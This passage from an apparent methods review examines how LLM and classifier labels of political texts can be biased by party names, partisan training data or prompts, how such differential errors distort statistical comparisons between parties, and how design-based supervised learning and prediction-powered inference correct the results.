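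A model's opinions, even if measured reliably, would not show how it labels text. A human coder who favours higher taxes can still recognise a sentence that opposes them, and so can a model. A classifier can also treat parties unequally without expressing any opinions. Verhoeven and colleagues' classifier, for example, did far worse on right-leaning publishers when its training data had left them out. A platform using it would have mislabelled right-leaning outlets far more often than others.

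The websites that a model cites are weak evidence too. DeVerna and colleagues found that chatbots with web search mostly cited sites whose links Democrats share more often than Republicans do. Relying on such sites could lead to unequal errors, but a researcher would have to compare the chatbots' verdicts on the two parties' claims to show that it does.

### The same statement under different party names

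A researcher can measure a party-cue effect by changing only the party's name in a text. *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts* (Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, 2017) reports an experiment of this kind with human coders. The researchers took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", and removed anything that identified the party. They then randomly inserted one of four party names, or none, after "We". Ten coders judged whether each statement was positive, negative or neutral towards immigration.

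Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Each model labelled every statement in all five versions, ten times over, and the most frequent answer counted. The table shows the effect of each party name compared with no name. A positive number means that the name made labels more favourable to immigration, and 0 means no effect:

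| Party named | Human coders | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | 1.06 | 2.19 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | 0.00 | 1.03 |
| People's Party (centre-right) | −0.09 | −0.37 |
| Freedom Party (radical right) | −0.80 | −2.77 |

These numbers are changes in log-odds. An effect of 1.06 multiplies the odds of a more positive label by e¹·⁰⁶, or about 2.9, and an effect of 2.19 multiplies them by about 8.9. People reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party, while the models reacted to all four names and more strongly. The direction was the same for both, and it matches the parties' reputations on immigration. (The abstract of the Austrian study describes the Freedom Party result the other way round, but the regression that Vallejo Vera and Driggers reproduced from its data shows more negative labels.)

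Averaged over all the statements, the Greens' name raised the LLMs' share of positive labels by 13.9 percentage points. The Freedom Party's name lowered it by 15.9 points and raised the share of negative labels by 17.2 points. To compare the LLMs with human coders, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024, preprint) used the same statistical model for both. In that comparison, the Greens' name raised the probability of a positive label by 22 points for human coders and 45.6 points for the LLMs. The LLMs' 45.6-point effect is probably so much larger than their 13.9-point average because it describes a typical statement, whereas the average includes statements so clear that no party name would change their label.

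Party names affected the labels most when the wording was ambiguous. Adding the Social Democrats' name turned 18% of GPT-4o's neutral labels positive and none negative, while human coders changed similar shares of theirs to positive and to negative. When a statement sounded negative and carried the Freedom Party's name, the models labelled it negative almost every time, while human coders did so 80% of the time.

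Vallejo Vera and Driggers then told the models to ignore the party. The names still influenced the labels, and the effect of the two left-wing names grew slightly. Deleting the names before labelling is therefore safer than telling the models to ignore them.

The effect also depends on the topic. Vallejo Vera and Driggers found no systematic difference in labels between party names on 200 statements from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases, most of them about less divisive issues. The models seem to rely on a party's name when its position is well known and the text is ambiguous. This may be why Benoit and colleagues saw almost no change when they removed party names from their manifesto summaries, which mostly stated positions plainly.

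Whether a party-cue effect is an error depends on what the researcher wants to measure. "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants" probably means something different from the Greens than from the Freedom Party, so a researcher who wants to know what the speaker meant could reasonably let the model use the party name. The name should be withheld in a study of whether the Freedom Party has softened its language, because the model would keep giving softer statements negative labels based on who made them, and the data would not show the change. Party names can also exaggerate the distance between parties, whereas Caliskan and colleagues found that manifesto scores were compressed towards the centre.

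Banik, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, offer a possible explanation for why names affect the labels so strongly. They compared human and model labels of bias in headlines and Facebook posts about the Israel–Palestine conflict. The models, including GPT-5, tended to judge a text by its sentiment towards the people or groups it named, and often mistook quoted speech for the writer's own view. The researchers inferred this from reading cases where human and model labels differed, and did not test it in an experiment.

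The party-cue results cover four models from 2023 and 2024, one language (German) and one country. But the test is easy to repeat because it needs no reference labels. A researcher only has to swap the names in her own texts and count how many labels change.

### Models trained on partisan text

The best-known early study of unequal errors, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023), tested whether political text in a model's training affects its later mistakes. The researchers made four versions of the 2019 model RoBERTa by continuing its training on left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums or right-leaning Reddit forums. They then fine-tuned all four on the same labelled examples of hate speech and false political claims, so the versions differed only in the partisan text they had been trained on.

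The extra training changed the opinions the model expressed, mostly by small amounts. The largest shift came from training on left-leaning Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale of the Political Compass.

Average performance changed less. On misinformation, the original RoBERTa had a balanced accuracy (the average of the recall for true and false items) of 88.8%. This fell to 88.6% after further pretraining on left-leaning news, 87.8% on left-leaning Reddit, 86.5% on right-leaning news and 86.0% on right-leaning Reddit. On one of the two hate speech tests, all five models scored within half a point of each other.

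The versions trained on left-leaning text were stricter with misinformation from right-leaning media and missed more of it from outlets such as CNN and the *New York Times*. The versions trained on right-leaning text did the opposite. For example, both left-trained versions accepted a false item that quoted Bernie Sanders on water prices in Flint, Michigan, and both right-trained versions correctly rejected it. The results were reversed for a false item about Donald Trump's claims of record crime.

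For hate speech, Feng and colleagues report the scores by the group under attack. Four of the ten groups are shown here, on a scale up to 100:

| Extra training text | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 83.7 | 86.9 |

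The left-trained versions were better at detecting hatred of Black and LGBTQ+ people, by one to two points. Feng and colleagues conclude that the right-trained versions were better at detecting hatred of men and white people. The right-trained versions did score slightly higher for white people, but the one trained on right-leaning Reddit had the lowest score of all for men.

The study shows that partisan training text can change which side's falsehoods a classifier misses while barely changing its average score. Feng and colleagues created this bias on purpose in a small model, so the study doesn't show that any commercial LLM has it. Combining the partisan versions of the model was a partial remedy, raising balanced accuracy on misinformation to 90.9%, compared with 88.6% for the best single version, apparently because the versions made different mistakes.

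### Political roles and socially acceptable answers

If a model's opinions determined its labels, changing those opinions would change the labels in a predictable direction. Debevc and colleagues tested this without further training by telling models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families to answer as a person with a given political outlook, such as left-libertarian or right-authoritarian.

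The larger models' questionnaire answers changed greatly with the role they were given. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters scored −2.73 on the economic scale with no role, 6.94 when told to favour free markets and −7.42 when told to be a Marxist. Its labels changed much less. On 13,320 texts, some of them hate speech, the roles and their wording typically shifted the models' average estimated probability of hate speech by no more than 0.13, though that could still change the label of a borderline text.

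How well the models recognised hatred depended on the group under attack, whatever role the prompt gave them. With no role, they were worst at recognising hatred of women and best at recognising hatred of LGBTQ+ people. The probability that a model rated a hateful text as more hateful than a harmless one was 0.57 for women and 0.69 for LGBTQ+ people, where 0.5 is chance.

In a second task, the models judged whether the wording of 30 debate topics was positive or negative towards its subject. Giving the models a political role lowered their accuracy by 9.9 percentage points for left-wing roles, 11.1 for right-wing roles and 2.6 for a centrist role. A researcher who asks a model to "answer as a conservative" to balance its supposed leanings may therefore get worse labels. Thirty topics are too few for firm conclusions about on which subjects accuracy fell most, and Debevc and colleagues did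 not compare errors on texts from different parties. They write that a claim about fairness would need matched examples that differ only in the group concerned.

A model may also avoid labels that sound harsh or extreme. Psychologists call the human version of this habit social-desirability bias, the tendency to give acceptable answers instead of accurate ones. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, looked for it in three open models with 7 billion parameters, which labelled tweets from published test sets. The table gives percentages. The first two columns show how many tweets received each label, and the last two show the models' errors on hate speech:

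| | Labelled as against abortion | Labelled as hate speech | Hateful tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 67.5 | 43.0 | – | – |
| Zephyr | 27.9 | 43.0 | 31.6 | 23.9 |
| Mistral | 43.9 | 75.2 | 5.1 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 43.9 | 70.6 | 6.5 | 53.3 |

All three models undercounted opposition to abortion by 24 to 40 percentage points and labeled too many tweets neutral. Adding language about safety and fairness to the prompt further lowered the share of tweets Mistral labeled as opposed, to 37.1%. Asking it to reason first raised the share to 53.9%, still well below the reference share of 67.5%.

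On hate speech, the models erred in opposite directions. Mistral and Qwen2.5 flagged more than half of the harmless tweets. Zephyr flagged exactly the right number of tweets, but only because the hateful tweets it missed and the harmless ones it flagged each made up about 13.6% of all tweets. If one party's supporters had posted most of the missed tweets and the other's most of the wrongly flagged ones, a comparison of the two parties would have been badly wrong despite the correct total.

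Kotte did not break the errors down by party, but in the United States opposition to abortion is more common among Republicans, so a model that labels opposition as neutral would probably make Republican politicians look more moderate than they are. Swapping party names would not reveal this, because the error comes from the opinion in the text, whichever party is named. The finding comes from small models and 280 tweets on one issue, so it does not show that a leading model of late 2026 has the same fault.

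### Why one side's supporters get flagged more often

Platforms face accusations of bias because they sanction conservatives more often than liberals. The difference may come from unfair rules or classifiers, or from conservatives breaking the rules more often. MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) summarises a study in *Nature* by Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues that tried to separate these explanations.

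The researchers sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 US election, half with a pro-Trump hashtag and half with a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. The Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 sites. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people also rated them, because critics suspect fact-checkers of leaning left. Both sets of ratings showed the same gap. The researchers found similar patterns in seven other datasets covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

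Mosleh and colleagues conclude that a neutral policy against misinformation would still lead to more suspensions of conservatives, so unequal suspensions are not evidence of bias. They add that this doesn't rule out bias by the platforms, and that politically active Twitter users do not represent Americans in general. Twitter also suspends accounts for reasons other than misinformation, so the link between the gap in suspensions and the gap in sharing misinformation is indirect.

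Reason, a libertarian magazine, compared the study with JD Vance's complaint that platforms are politically biased, and raised the problem of who defines misinformation. The balanced panels are a good answer to the charge that the raters were partisan, but they do not show whether the 60 sites were a fair selection. The ratings also apply to whole sites, so they cannot show whether the links led to false stories.

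X's Community Notes offers a check that doesn't depend on fact-checkers or site ratings, because a note needs approval from raters who usually disagree. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied notes on English-language posts from January 2023 to June 2024. Of the 19,569 notes rated helpful, 70% were on posts by Republicans and 30% on posts by Democrats, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. The ratio fell to 1.7 or 2.1 when the researchers used only one of their two methods for inferring a user's party from the accounts the user followed or was followed by. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The objectivity of Community Notes?* (2025), Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented among X's users, so the number of Republicans on X does not explain the gap.

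Critics answer that volunteers choose which posts to question. Science 2.0, a science blog, argued that Democrats may ask for more notes on their opponents' posts. As a rough check, the published figures can be split into two ratios. Republican posts attracted 60% of all proposed notes, a ratio of 1.5 to 1, and eager Democratic volunteers could explain this part of the gap. But raters also found 10.4% of the notes on Republican posts helpful, compared with 6.8% of those on Democratic posts, which is also about 1.5 to 1. Multiplying the two ratios gives the total of 2.3. If Democrats had been proposing notes mainly for partisan advantage, raters from both sides should have rejected a larger share of the notes on Republican posts than of those on Democratic posts.

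This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. False Democratic posts that nobody questioned never reached the raters. The agreement requirement also excludes posts on which the two sides can't agree. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) argue in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* that the system therefore leaves too much polarising content without notes. If one side posts more of that content, the ratio among published notes will be wrong, and the direction of the error can't be determined from the notes alone.

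The evidence, together with Törnberg and Chueri's finding that radical-right parties link to less reliable outlets, makes it likely that the American right did share more misinformation in these years. The size of the difference is much less clear. The evidence also doesn't show whether a particular classifier treats the two sides equally, since the classifier could exaggerate a real difference.

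### Which test can separate a real difference from classifier bias

Suppose a classifier flags 8% of one party's posts and 4% of the other's. To find out how much of the gap is real, researchers need the classifier's recall and false positive rate for each party.

To measure them, she draws a random sample of each party's posts, including posts that the classifier did not flag. Coders, who should come from both political sides, then label the sample using a written definition and the evidence needed to check each claim, without seeing the classifier's label or the author's party. If recall and the rate of false flags are the same for both parties, any remaining gap in flagged shares reflects a real difference under that definition. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because it can differ between parties that the classifier treats the same way, as the fact-checking example showed.

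The sample has to be large. Suppose the classifier finds 90% of one party's misinformation and 80% of the other's. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 200 misinformation posts from each party. If misinformation makes up 2% of posts, a simple random sample would need about 10,000 posts per party. Researchers can reduce the work by labelling a larger share of the flagged posts than of the others and weighting the results to match the full set. They can't leave out the unflagged posts, because those contain the misinformation that the classifier missed.

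Swapping party names is a much easier test, but it only shows whether the name itself changes the label. The sentences must sound natural from either party. A classifier can pass and still make more errors on one party's statements, for example because it handles that party's favourite topics or slang badly.

To test a platform's penalties for political bias, researchers would instead need to compare users on opposite political sides who shared similar amounts of low-quality content. If the platform still suspended one side more often, bias would be a more plausible explanation, provided that the two groups broke other rules equally often.

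Even the full test depends on a shared definition of misinformation. If left-wing and right-wing coders disagree about which posts are misleading, the researcher can calculate the error rates twice, once with each side's labels. If a gap between the parties appears in both calculations, it doesn't depend on which side defines misinformation. If it appears in only one, the disagreement is about the concept, and labelling more posts won't resolve it.

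## What labelling errors do to the statistical results

Suppose two parties each publish 1,000 posts, and 10% of each party's posts are false. A classifier finds 80% of the false posts from both parties. It also wrongly flags 2% of party A's true posts and 6% of party B's:

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 100 | 100 |
| False posts flagged | 80 | 80 |
| True posts wrongly flagged | 18 | 54 |
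| All flagged posts | 98 | 134 |
| Share of posts flagged | 9.8% | 13.4% |

The parties behaved identically, but the classifier flags 37% more misinformation from party B. A standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.01, so chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in a hundred samples. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so they would report that party B spreads more misinformation. The flag rates do differ, but the test treats every flag as correct, so it can't show that the classifier caused the difference.

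Collecting more posts would make the researcher more certain of a difference that does not exist. With 10,000 posts from each party, the gap would still be about 3.6 percentage points, but its margin of error would shrink from 2.8 points to 0.9.

The cause is differential error, since the rate of false flags is three times as high for party B. Overall accuracy does little to reveal the problem, because the classifier labels about 94% of all posts correctly. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even an LLM with 95% accuracy can bias an estimate if its errors are related to the variables under study. In a simple comparison of shares, if 95% of each party's posts are labelled correctly, each party's share can be wrong by at most 5 percentage points and the gap between them by at most 10. But when only 10% of posts are false, an error of that size can create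 or reverse almost any difference between the parties.

For example, suppose that 13% of party A's posts were false and 10% of party B's, with the same error rates as before. The classifier would flag 12.1% of party A's posts and 13.4% of party B's, so party B would wrongly appear to have the higher rate of misinformation.

### Equal error rates shrink a real gap

Errors also distort a comparison when the classifier treats both parties in the same way. Rearranging the earlier formula for the share of flagged posts gives

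flagged share = false-positive rate + (recall − false-positive rate) × prevalence

where the false-positive rate is another name for the rate of false flags. If recall and the false-positive rate are the same for both parties, the first term cancels when one share is subtracted from the other:

gap in flagged shares = (recall − false-positive rate) × real gap

If a classifier has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 4% for both parties' posts, the measured gap between the parties is 0.76 times the real one. For example, if 10% of one party's posts and 13% of the other's are false, the classifier flags 11.6% and 13.9%, so a real gap of 3 percentage points is measured as 2.3.

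Labelling errors that shrink the gap between parties can also make it statistically insignificant. With 1,000 posts from each party and perfect labels, the 3-point gap would have a p-value of about 0.04, which is significant by the usual standard. With the classifier's labels, the p-value is about 0.13, and the researcher would report no clear difference. Collecting more posts would eventually make the smaller gap significant, but the estimate would still be about a quarter too small.

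### Thousands of comparisons with LLM labels

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025, *Large Language Model Hacking*) tested how often such errors change a conclusion. They had 18 language models repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets that people had already labelled. The tasks included identifying misinformation and classifying sentences from British manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families and ranged from 1 billion parameters to more than 70 billion. With five to seven prompts for each task, the models produced 13 million labels.

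The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic sentences than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression with the human labels and others with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They treated the result from the human labels as correct and counted four kinds of error:

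| | Result with human labels | Result with LLM labels |
|---|---|---|
| Type I (false positive) | No significant difference | Significant difference |
| Type II (false negative) | Significant difference | No significant difference |
| Type S (sign) | Significant difference | Significant difference in the opposite direction |
| Type M (magnitude) | Significant difference | Same direction, but a different size |

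The table below gives error rates in percent for four of the models, with random labels for comparison. The first column averages the error rate for hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference with the rate for those where they did. The last column shows how far the estimated differences were from the human-label estimates, on average, when the direction was right:

| | Wrong conclusions | Type I | Type II | Type S | Type M |
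|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.3 | 25.8 | 59.1 | 15.7 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 29.3 | 37.0 | 6.9 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 31.6 | 25.7 | 32.4 | 5.0 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.2 | 26.3 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 40.5 |
| Random labels | 52.6 | 8.0 | 93.0 | 4.3 | – |

Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases, and labels from the smallest did so in about half, hardly better than random labels. Larger models missed fewer real differences and got the direction of fewer wrong, but size did less to prevent false positives. The false-positive rate fell from 32.7% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 26.9% for the largest, but GPT-4o's rate of 26.3% was slightly higher than the smallest Llama model's. The Llama model with 70 billion parameters had an overall error rate only 5 percentage points lower than the one with 8 billion.

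The sizes of the estimated differences were also unreliable. Even with GPT-4o's labels, only 2.7% of the differences that the regression correctly identified as significant were within 10% of the estimate from human labels. A researcher could therefore correctly find that Conservative manifestos are further right than Labour ones but badly misjudge the size of the gap.

### Choosing the labels that give the desired result

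Baumann and colleagues' *Large Language Model Hacking* is named after p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports one that gives a significant result. A researcher who labels data with an LLM can do the same by trying many models and prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%.

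These figures describe the worst result for each hypothesis among at least 90 combinations of 18 models and at least five prompts. They show how often someone could deliberately produce a wrong result, not how often an honest researcher would get one. Some of the models were too weak for a careful researcher to choose, but even with only the seven best, a false positive was possible for 69.7% of hypotheses, and a real difference could be hidden in 68.1% of cases.

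A researcher can do this without being dishonest. She may try one prompt, find the result implausible, suspect the prompt and rewrite it until the result looks sensible. Each new version seems like an improvement, and the published article may describe only the last one.

### What predicted a wrong conclusion

Baumann and colleagues also looked for factors that would help a researcher predict a wrong conclusion. Together, the factors they measured explained only about 15% of the variation in errors, so most errors were unpredictable. More than half of that 15% came from whether the human labels showed a significant difference, which a researcher without human labels cannot know. The task accounted for another fifth of the 15%. The error rate was as low as 5% for recognising humour, but above 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying political ideology and judging factual accuracy.

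Error rates were highest when the p-value was close to 0.05, reaching about 70%. Some of this is unavoidable, since a few changed labels are enough to move a p-value of 0.049 to 0.051. But highly significant results could be wrong too, as in the two-party example with 10,000 posts.

A model's weighted F1 score accounted for 7.7% of the explained variation. Better labels led to fewer wrong conclusions on average, and wrong conclusions usually occurred more than 40% of the time when F1 was below 0.5. But in one task, some combinations with an F1 of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. F1 measures how many labelling errors there are, but the bias in a comparison depends on which group those errors fall in.

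Whether a prompt was short or detailed, and whether it included examples, accounted for almost none of the explained variation. Prompts still matter, because a good prompt raises F1, and the analysis counted that benefit under F1.

Agreement between human coders did not predict the error rate either. Dallas Card doubts this finding in *Language Model Hacking*, his blog post about the study, because most of the datasets had a Krippendorff's alpha of 1.0, which he finds hard to believe. Baumann and colleagues had removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which raised alpha and left little variation to analyse. The finding is therefore weak evidence that agreement between coders is irrelevant.

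### How far to trust the 31% figure

Card accepts the main finding, that different models and prompts can produce very different results, but has doubts about the error rates. This is partly because about half of the hypotheses did not use the datasets' original information, such as an author's party or sex. Many of these compared texts split by length or by whether they contained a certain word, and few political scientists would test such a hypothesis. The length or the word might also influence the model's label directly, creating differential error that a more natural comparison might not have.

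Card also argues that a true difference of exactly zero is rare in social data. If two groups differ slightly, the human labels may miss the difference because there are too few texts, and a model that detects it is then counted as making a Type I error. Splitting the texts at random avoids this problem, because any difference between the groups is then due to chance. Baumann and colleagues included such splits, but Card thinks they made too little use of them.

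The human labels could also be wrong. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 LLMs and three doctoral students, who worked independently from the same instructions. The LLMs, apart from an older, weaker one, agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. The models also disagreed most about the texts that the students disagreed on. Some of the model errors that Baumann and colleagues counted may therefore be reasonable readings of unclear texts, although they had removed many such texts.

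Even if a model agrees with human coders as often as they agree with each other, differential error is still possible. Two coders might disagree on 10% of posts, spread evenly over both parties, while the model disagrees with each coder on 10% of posts, mostly ones about party B. The 14-study comparison was not designed to test this, and its 100 texts per study would be too few to measure error rates separately for each party.

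A careful political scientist who used a leading model of late 2026 to study a large, well-known difference would probably not get an error rate of 31%. Baumann and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025. However, other studies have found the same problem in published research, so it isn't only a product of artificial hypotheses.

### Satire and the quality of online discussion

One such study looked at political discussion on YouTube. Mark Boukes had compared replies to satirical news videos with replies to other videos, using human coders to rate qualities including how rational, uncivil and political the replies were. In *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025) had four LLMs label 2,459 of the same replies. They wrote one prompt from the original codebook, made three variants that changed only its punctuation or wording, and based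 a fifth on another study's instructions. They tested all 20 combinations of model and prompt and reported the results for rationality in detail.

Sixteen of the 20 combinations gave a share of rational replies that differed significantly from the human coders' share, although the labels were acceptable by the usual standards. Most combinations agreed with the coders on 84% or 85% of replies, and 17 had a macro F1 of at least 0.6, which the researchers considered reasonable for a difficult concept. With the codebook prompts, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 labelled too few replies as rational.

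The conclusion about satire changed too. The human labels showed no significant relationship between satire and rationality, but all 20 sets of LLM labels showed a positive one. In most sets the correlation differed significantly from the human coders', and the exceptions all used the prompt from the other study. A researcher using any of the codebook prompts would have concluded that satirical videos get more rational replies, which the human labels didn't support.

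Stolwijk and colleagues tested whether the models' errors were random. They simulated 20 annotators who each got 85% of the labels right and made their mistakes independently. All 20 simulated annotators would agree with the human coders on about 4% of replies (0.85^20), but all 20 LLM combinations agreed with them on about 20%. On the remaining replies, the models agreed with each other more than with the coders. Averaging several models does not cancel out such shared errors, and research teams using different models could all reach the same wrong result.

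Choosing the model with the highest F1 would not have helped, because across all the concepts F1 had no significant relationship with how far the correlation was from the human result. For rationality, combinations with a higher F1 gave correlations further from the human result. However, this finding is based on only 20 combinations of four models with related prompts, and the researchers chose rationality because it showed the pattern most clearly.

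Yang (2025) and colleagues at Purdue University found that rerunning published political science analyses with LLM labels produced highly variable estimates and often changed the original conclusions. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) used eight LLMs to score pupils' essays from an education experiment. The estimated effect of the lessons ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the model, and a model's agreement with human scores did not reliably predict the direction or size of its error.

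Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (November 2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, showed with three datasets that the choice of measurement can reverse the sign of an estimated effect, so that a positive relationship looks negative. Averaging many runs of the same model would not have revealed the problem, because repeated runs show whether an estimate is stable, not whether it is correct.

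### Correcting the results with a random sample

If the researcher in the two-party example knew the classifier's error rates for each party, she could calculate each party's true share from its flagged share. For party B, she would subtract the false-positive rate, then divide by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates: (13.4% − 6%) / (80% − 6%) = 10%. The same calculation for party A gives 10%. She doesn't know these rates, but she can estimate them by having people label a random sample of each party's posts.

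Design-based supervised learning, which Naoki Egami and colleagues published in 2023, combines the sample with the classifier's labels. Every post gets a corrected label:

corrected label = predicted label + (R / π) × (hand label − predicted label)

R is 1 if people labelled the post and 0 if they didn't, and π is the probability that the researcher would choose that post for hand labelling. If nobody labelled it, the second part is zero and the post keeps its predicted label.

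Suppose she has people label a random 200 of each party's 1,000 posts, so π is 0.2 and R / π is 5 for each post in the sample. In the simplest version, the predicted label is the classifier's own, 1 for a flagged post and 0 for any other. The corrected labels are:

| | Predicted label | Hand label | Corrected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checked the post | 1 or 0 | None | Same as predicted |
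| People agreed with the classifier | 1 or 0 | Same | Same as predicted |
| True post, wrongly flagged | 1 | 0 | 1 + 5 × (0 − 1) = −4 |
| False post that the classifier missed | 0 | 1 | 0 + 5 × (1 − 0) = 5 |

The method uses corrected labels only in totals and averages, so a label of −4 does not have to make sense as a description of one post. People checked one post in five, so each wrongly flagged post in the sample represents about five in the full set. Changing its label from 1 to −4 removes its own flag from the total and offsets four more among the posts that nobody checked.

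In a typical sample of party B's posts, people would find about 11 true posts that the classifier had wrongly flagged and 4 false posts that it had missed. The corrected labels would add up to 134 − 5 × 11 + 5 × 4 = 99, or 9.9% of the 1,000 posts. For party A, they would find about 4 of each, so the total would be 98 − 5 × 4 + 5 × 4 = 98, or 9.8%. The false gap of 3.6 points would shrink to 0.1 points.

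A different random sample would give slightly different numbers, so the estimate has a wider margin of error than the classifier's labels seem to give. The table compares four ways of estimating the gap between the parties:

| | Average estimate of the gap | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's labels for all posts | 3.6 points | ±2.8 points |
| Hand labels for 200 posts per party | 0 | ±5.9 points |
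| Both, with the correction | 0 | ±4.9 points |
| Hand labels for all 1,000 posts per party | 0 | ±2.6 points |

The estimate from the classifier's labels alone has a narrow margin of error but is centred on the wrong value. The corrected estimate is right on average but only a little more precise than the estimate from the hand labels alone. The classifier's 2,000 labels added about as much precision as 87 more hand labels per party would have, on top of the existing 200.

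In the full method, a second model learns from the hand-labelled posts to predict the hand label from the classifier's label and other variables such as the party. The researcher divides the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model predicts the label of a post it was trained on. The full method can make the estimate more precise, and in the example it would reduce the margin from about 4.9 points to 4.5. The researcher can also use the corrected labels in a regression with many variables.

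Even if the second model predicts badly, the estimate is right on average because the hand labels correct the model's errors. The researcher must know each post's chance of being sampled for hand labelling, and that chance can't be zero. She can label a larger share of the flagged posts than of the others, as in the test for bias, because the formula divides by each post's chance of being sampled. The correction can't fix an incomplete definition, as Halterman and Keith's simulation of protest data showed.

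### Prediction-powered inference

In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published a related method, prediction-powered inference, which corrects the result instead of the individual labels. The researcher first runs the analysis on the classifier's labels as though they were all correct. She then uses the hand-labelled sample to estimate the error they introduce into the result, and subtracts it.

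For party B, the classifier would flag about 27 of the 200 sampled posts (16 false and 11 true), or 13.5%. People would find 20 of the 200 false, or 10%. The classifier's share is therefore 3.5 points too high, and subtracting this from 13.4% gives 9.9%, the same as before. The two methods give the same answer for a simple share from a random sample, but they can differ in a regression, because design-based supervised learning uses the second model and the sampling probabilities.

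Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared design-based supervised learning with prediction-powered inference on four datasets, with labels from BERT, DeepSeek-V3, Phi-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They varied the number of expert labels from 200 up to the size of the whole dataset and repeated each test 250 times. Below 200 expert labels, the methods became unstable. On average, both methods came closer to the result from expert labels for the whole dataset than the smaller set of expert labels did alone, and design-based supervised learning did better than prediction-powered inference.

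The exception was the misinformation dataset, the news articles that Verhoeven and colleagues had labelled by publisher. There, design-based supervised learning did worse than both prediction-powered inference and the expert labels alone, however many labels it had. The researchers could not find the reason. They checked that the calculations had converged, and agreement between the experts and the LLMs did not predict the problem. A researcher studying misinformation would be wise to run both methods and compare them with the result from hand labels alone.

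### The cost of correction

Corrections make researchers less likely to report false differences and more likely to miss real ones. In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, replacing some LLM labels with human ones and leaving the rest uncorrected gave false positives in 30% to 38% of cases. Design-based supervised learning lowered that rate considerably. Another method, confidence-driven inference, reduced it to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. In this method, people label more of the texts the LLM is likely to get wrong, and the analysis then adjusts for the uneven sampling.

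The share of real differences missed was up to 60 percentage points higher in the corrected analyses than in the uncorrected mixture. The uncorrected mixture missed fewer partly because its margins of error were too narrow, which also made it report differences that didn't exist. The higher miss rate is therefore not a flaw in the correction methods. In the two-party example, the margin after correction was ±4.9 points, so the researcher would usually miss a real gap of 3 points.

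Baumann and colleagues found that using only human labels often protected better against statistical errors than adding LLM labels. With 100 human labels alone, the false-positive rate was about 10%. With 1,000, conclusions were wrong about 20% of the time, less often than with any method that used LLM labels. They recommend collecting as many expert labels as possible, although strong LLMs could reduce the overall risk when only a few human labels were available.

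A small sample can easily have a low false-positive rate because it seldom shows a significant difference of any kind. If the 100 labels were split evenly between the two parties in the example, the margin of error would be about ±12 points, so the researcher would miss nearly every realistic gap.

The finding that human labels alone do best seems to conflict with Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues' result. It also surprised Card, because the correction should in theory use the same human labels more efficiently. He suggests that a few unusual cases may have distorted the average. The studies also used different measures, as Baumann and colleagues counted how often each method gave the same significance result as the full set of human labels, while Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured how far each method's estimates were from those based on all the expert labels.

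Dataset size may also explain part of the difference. Baumann and colleagues' datasets had between 150 and 10,000 texts, and the human labels could cover as much as 70% of a dataset. A sample that large will usually lead to the same conclusion as the full set, so an LLM adds little. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues found that the corrected estimates tended to improve as the number of LLM-labelled texts grew, while the estimates from expert labels alone stayed the same. Correction is therefore more likely to be worthwhile for a researcher with hundreds of thousands of posts than for one with 2,000.

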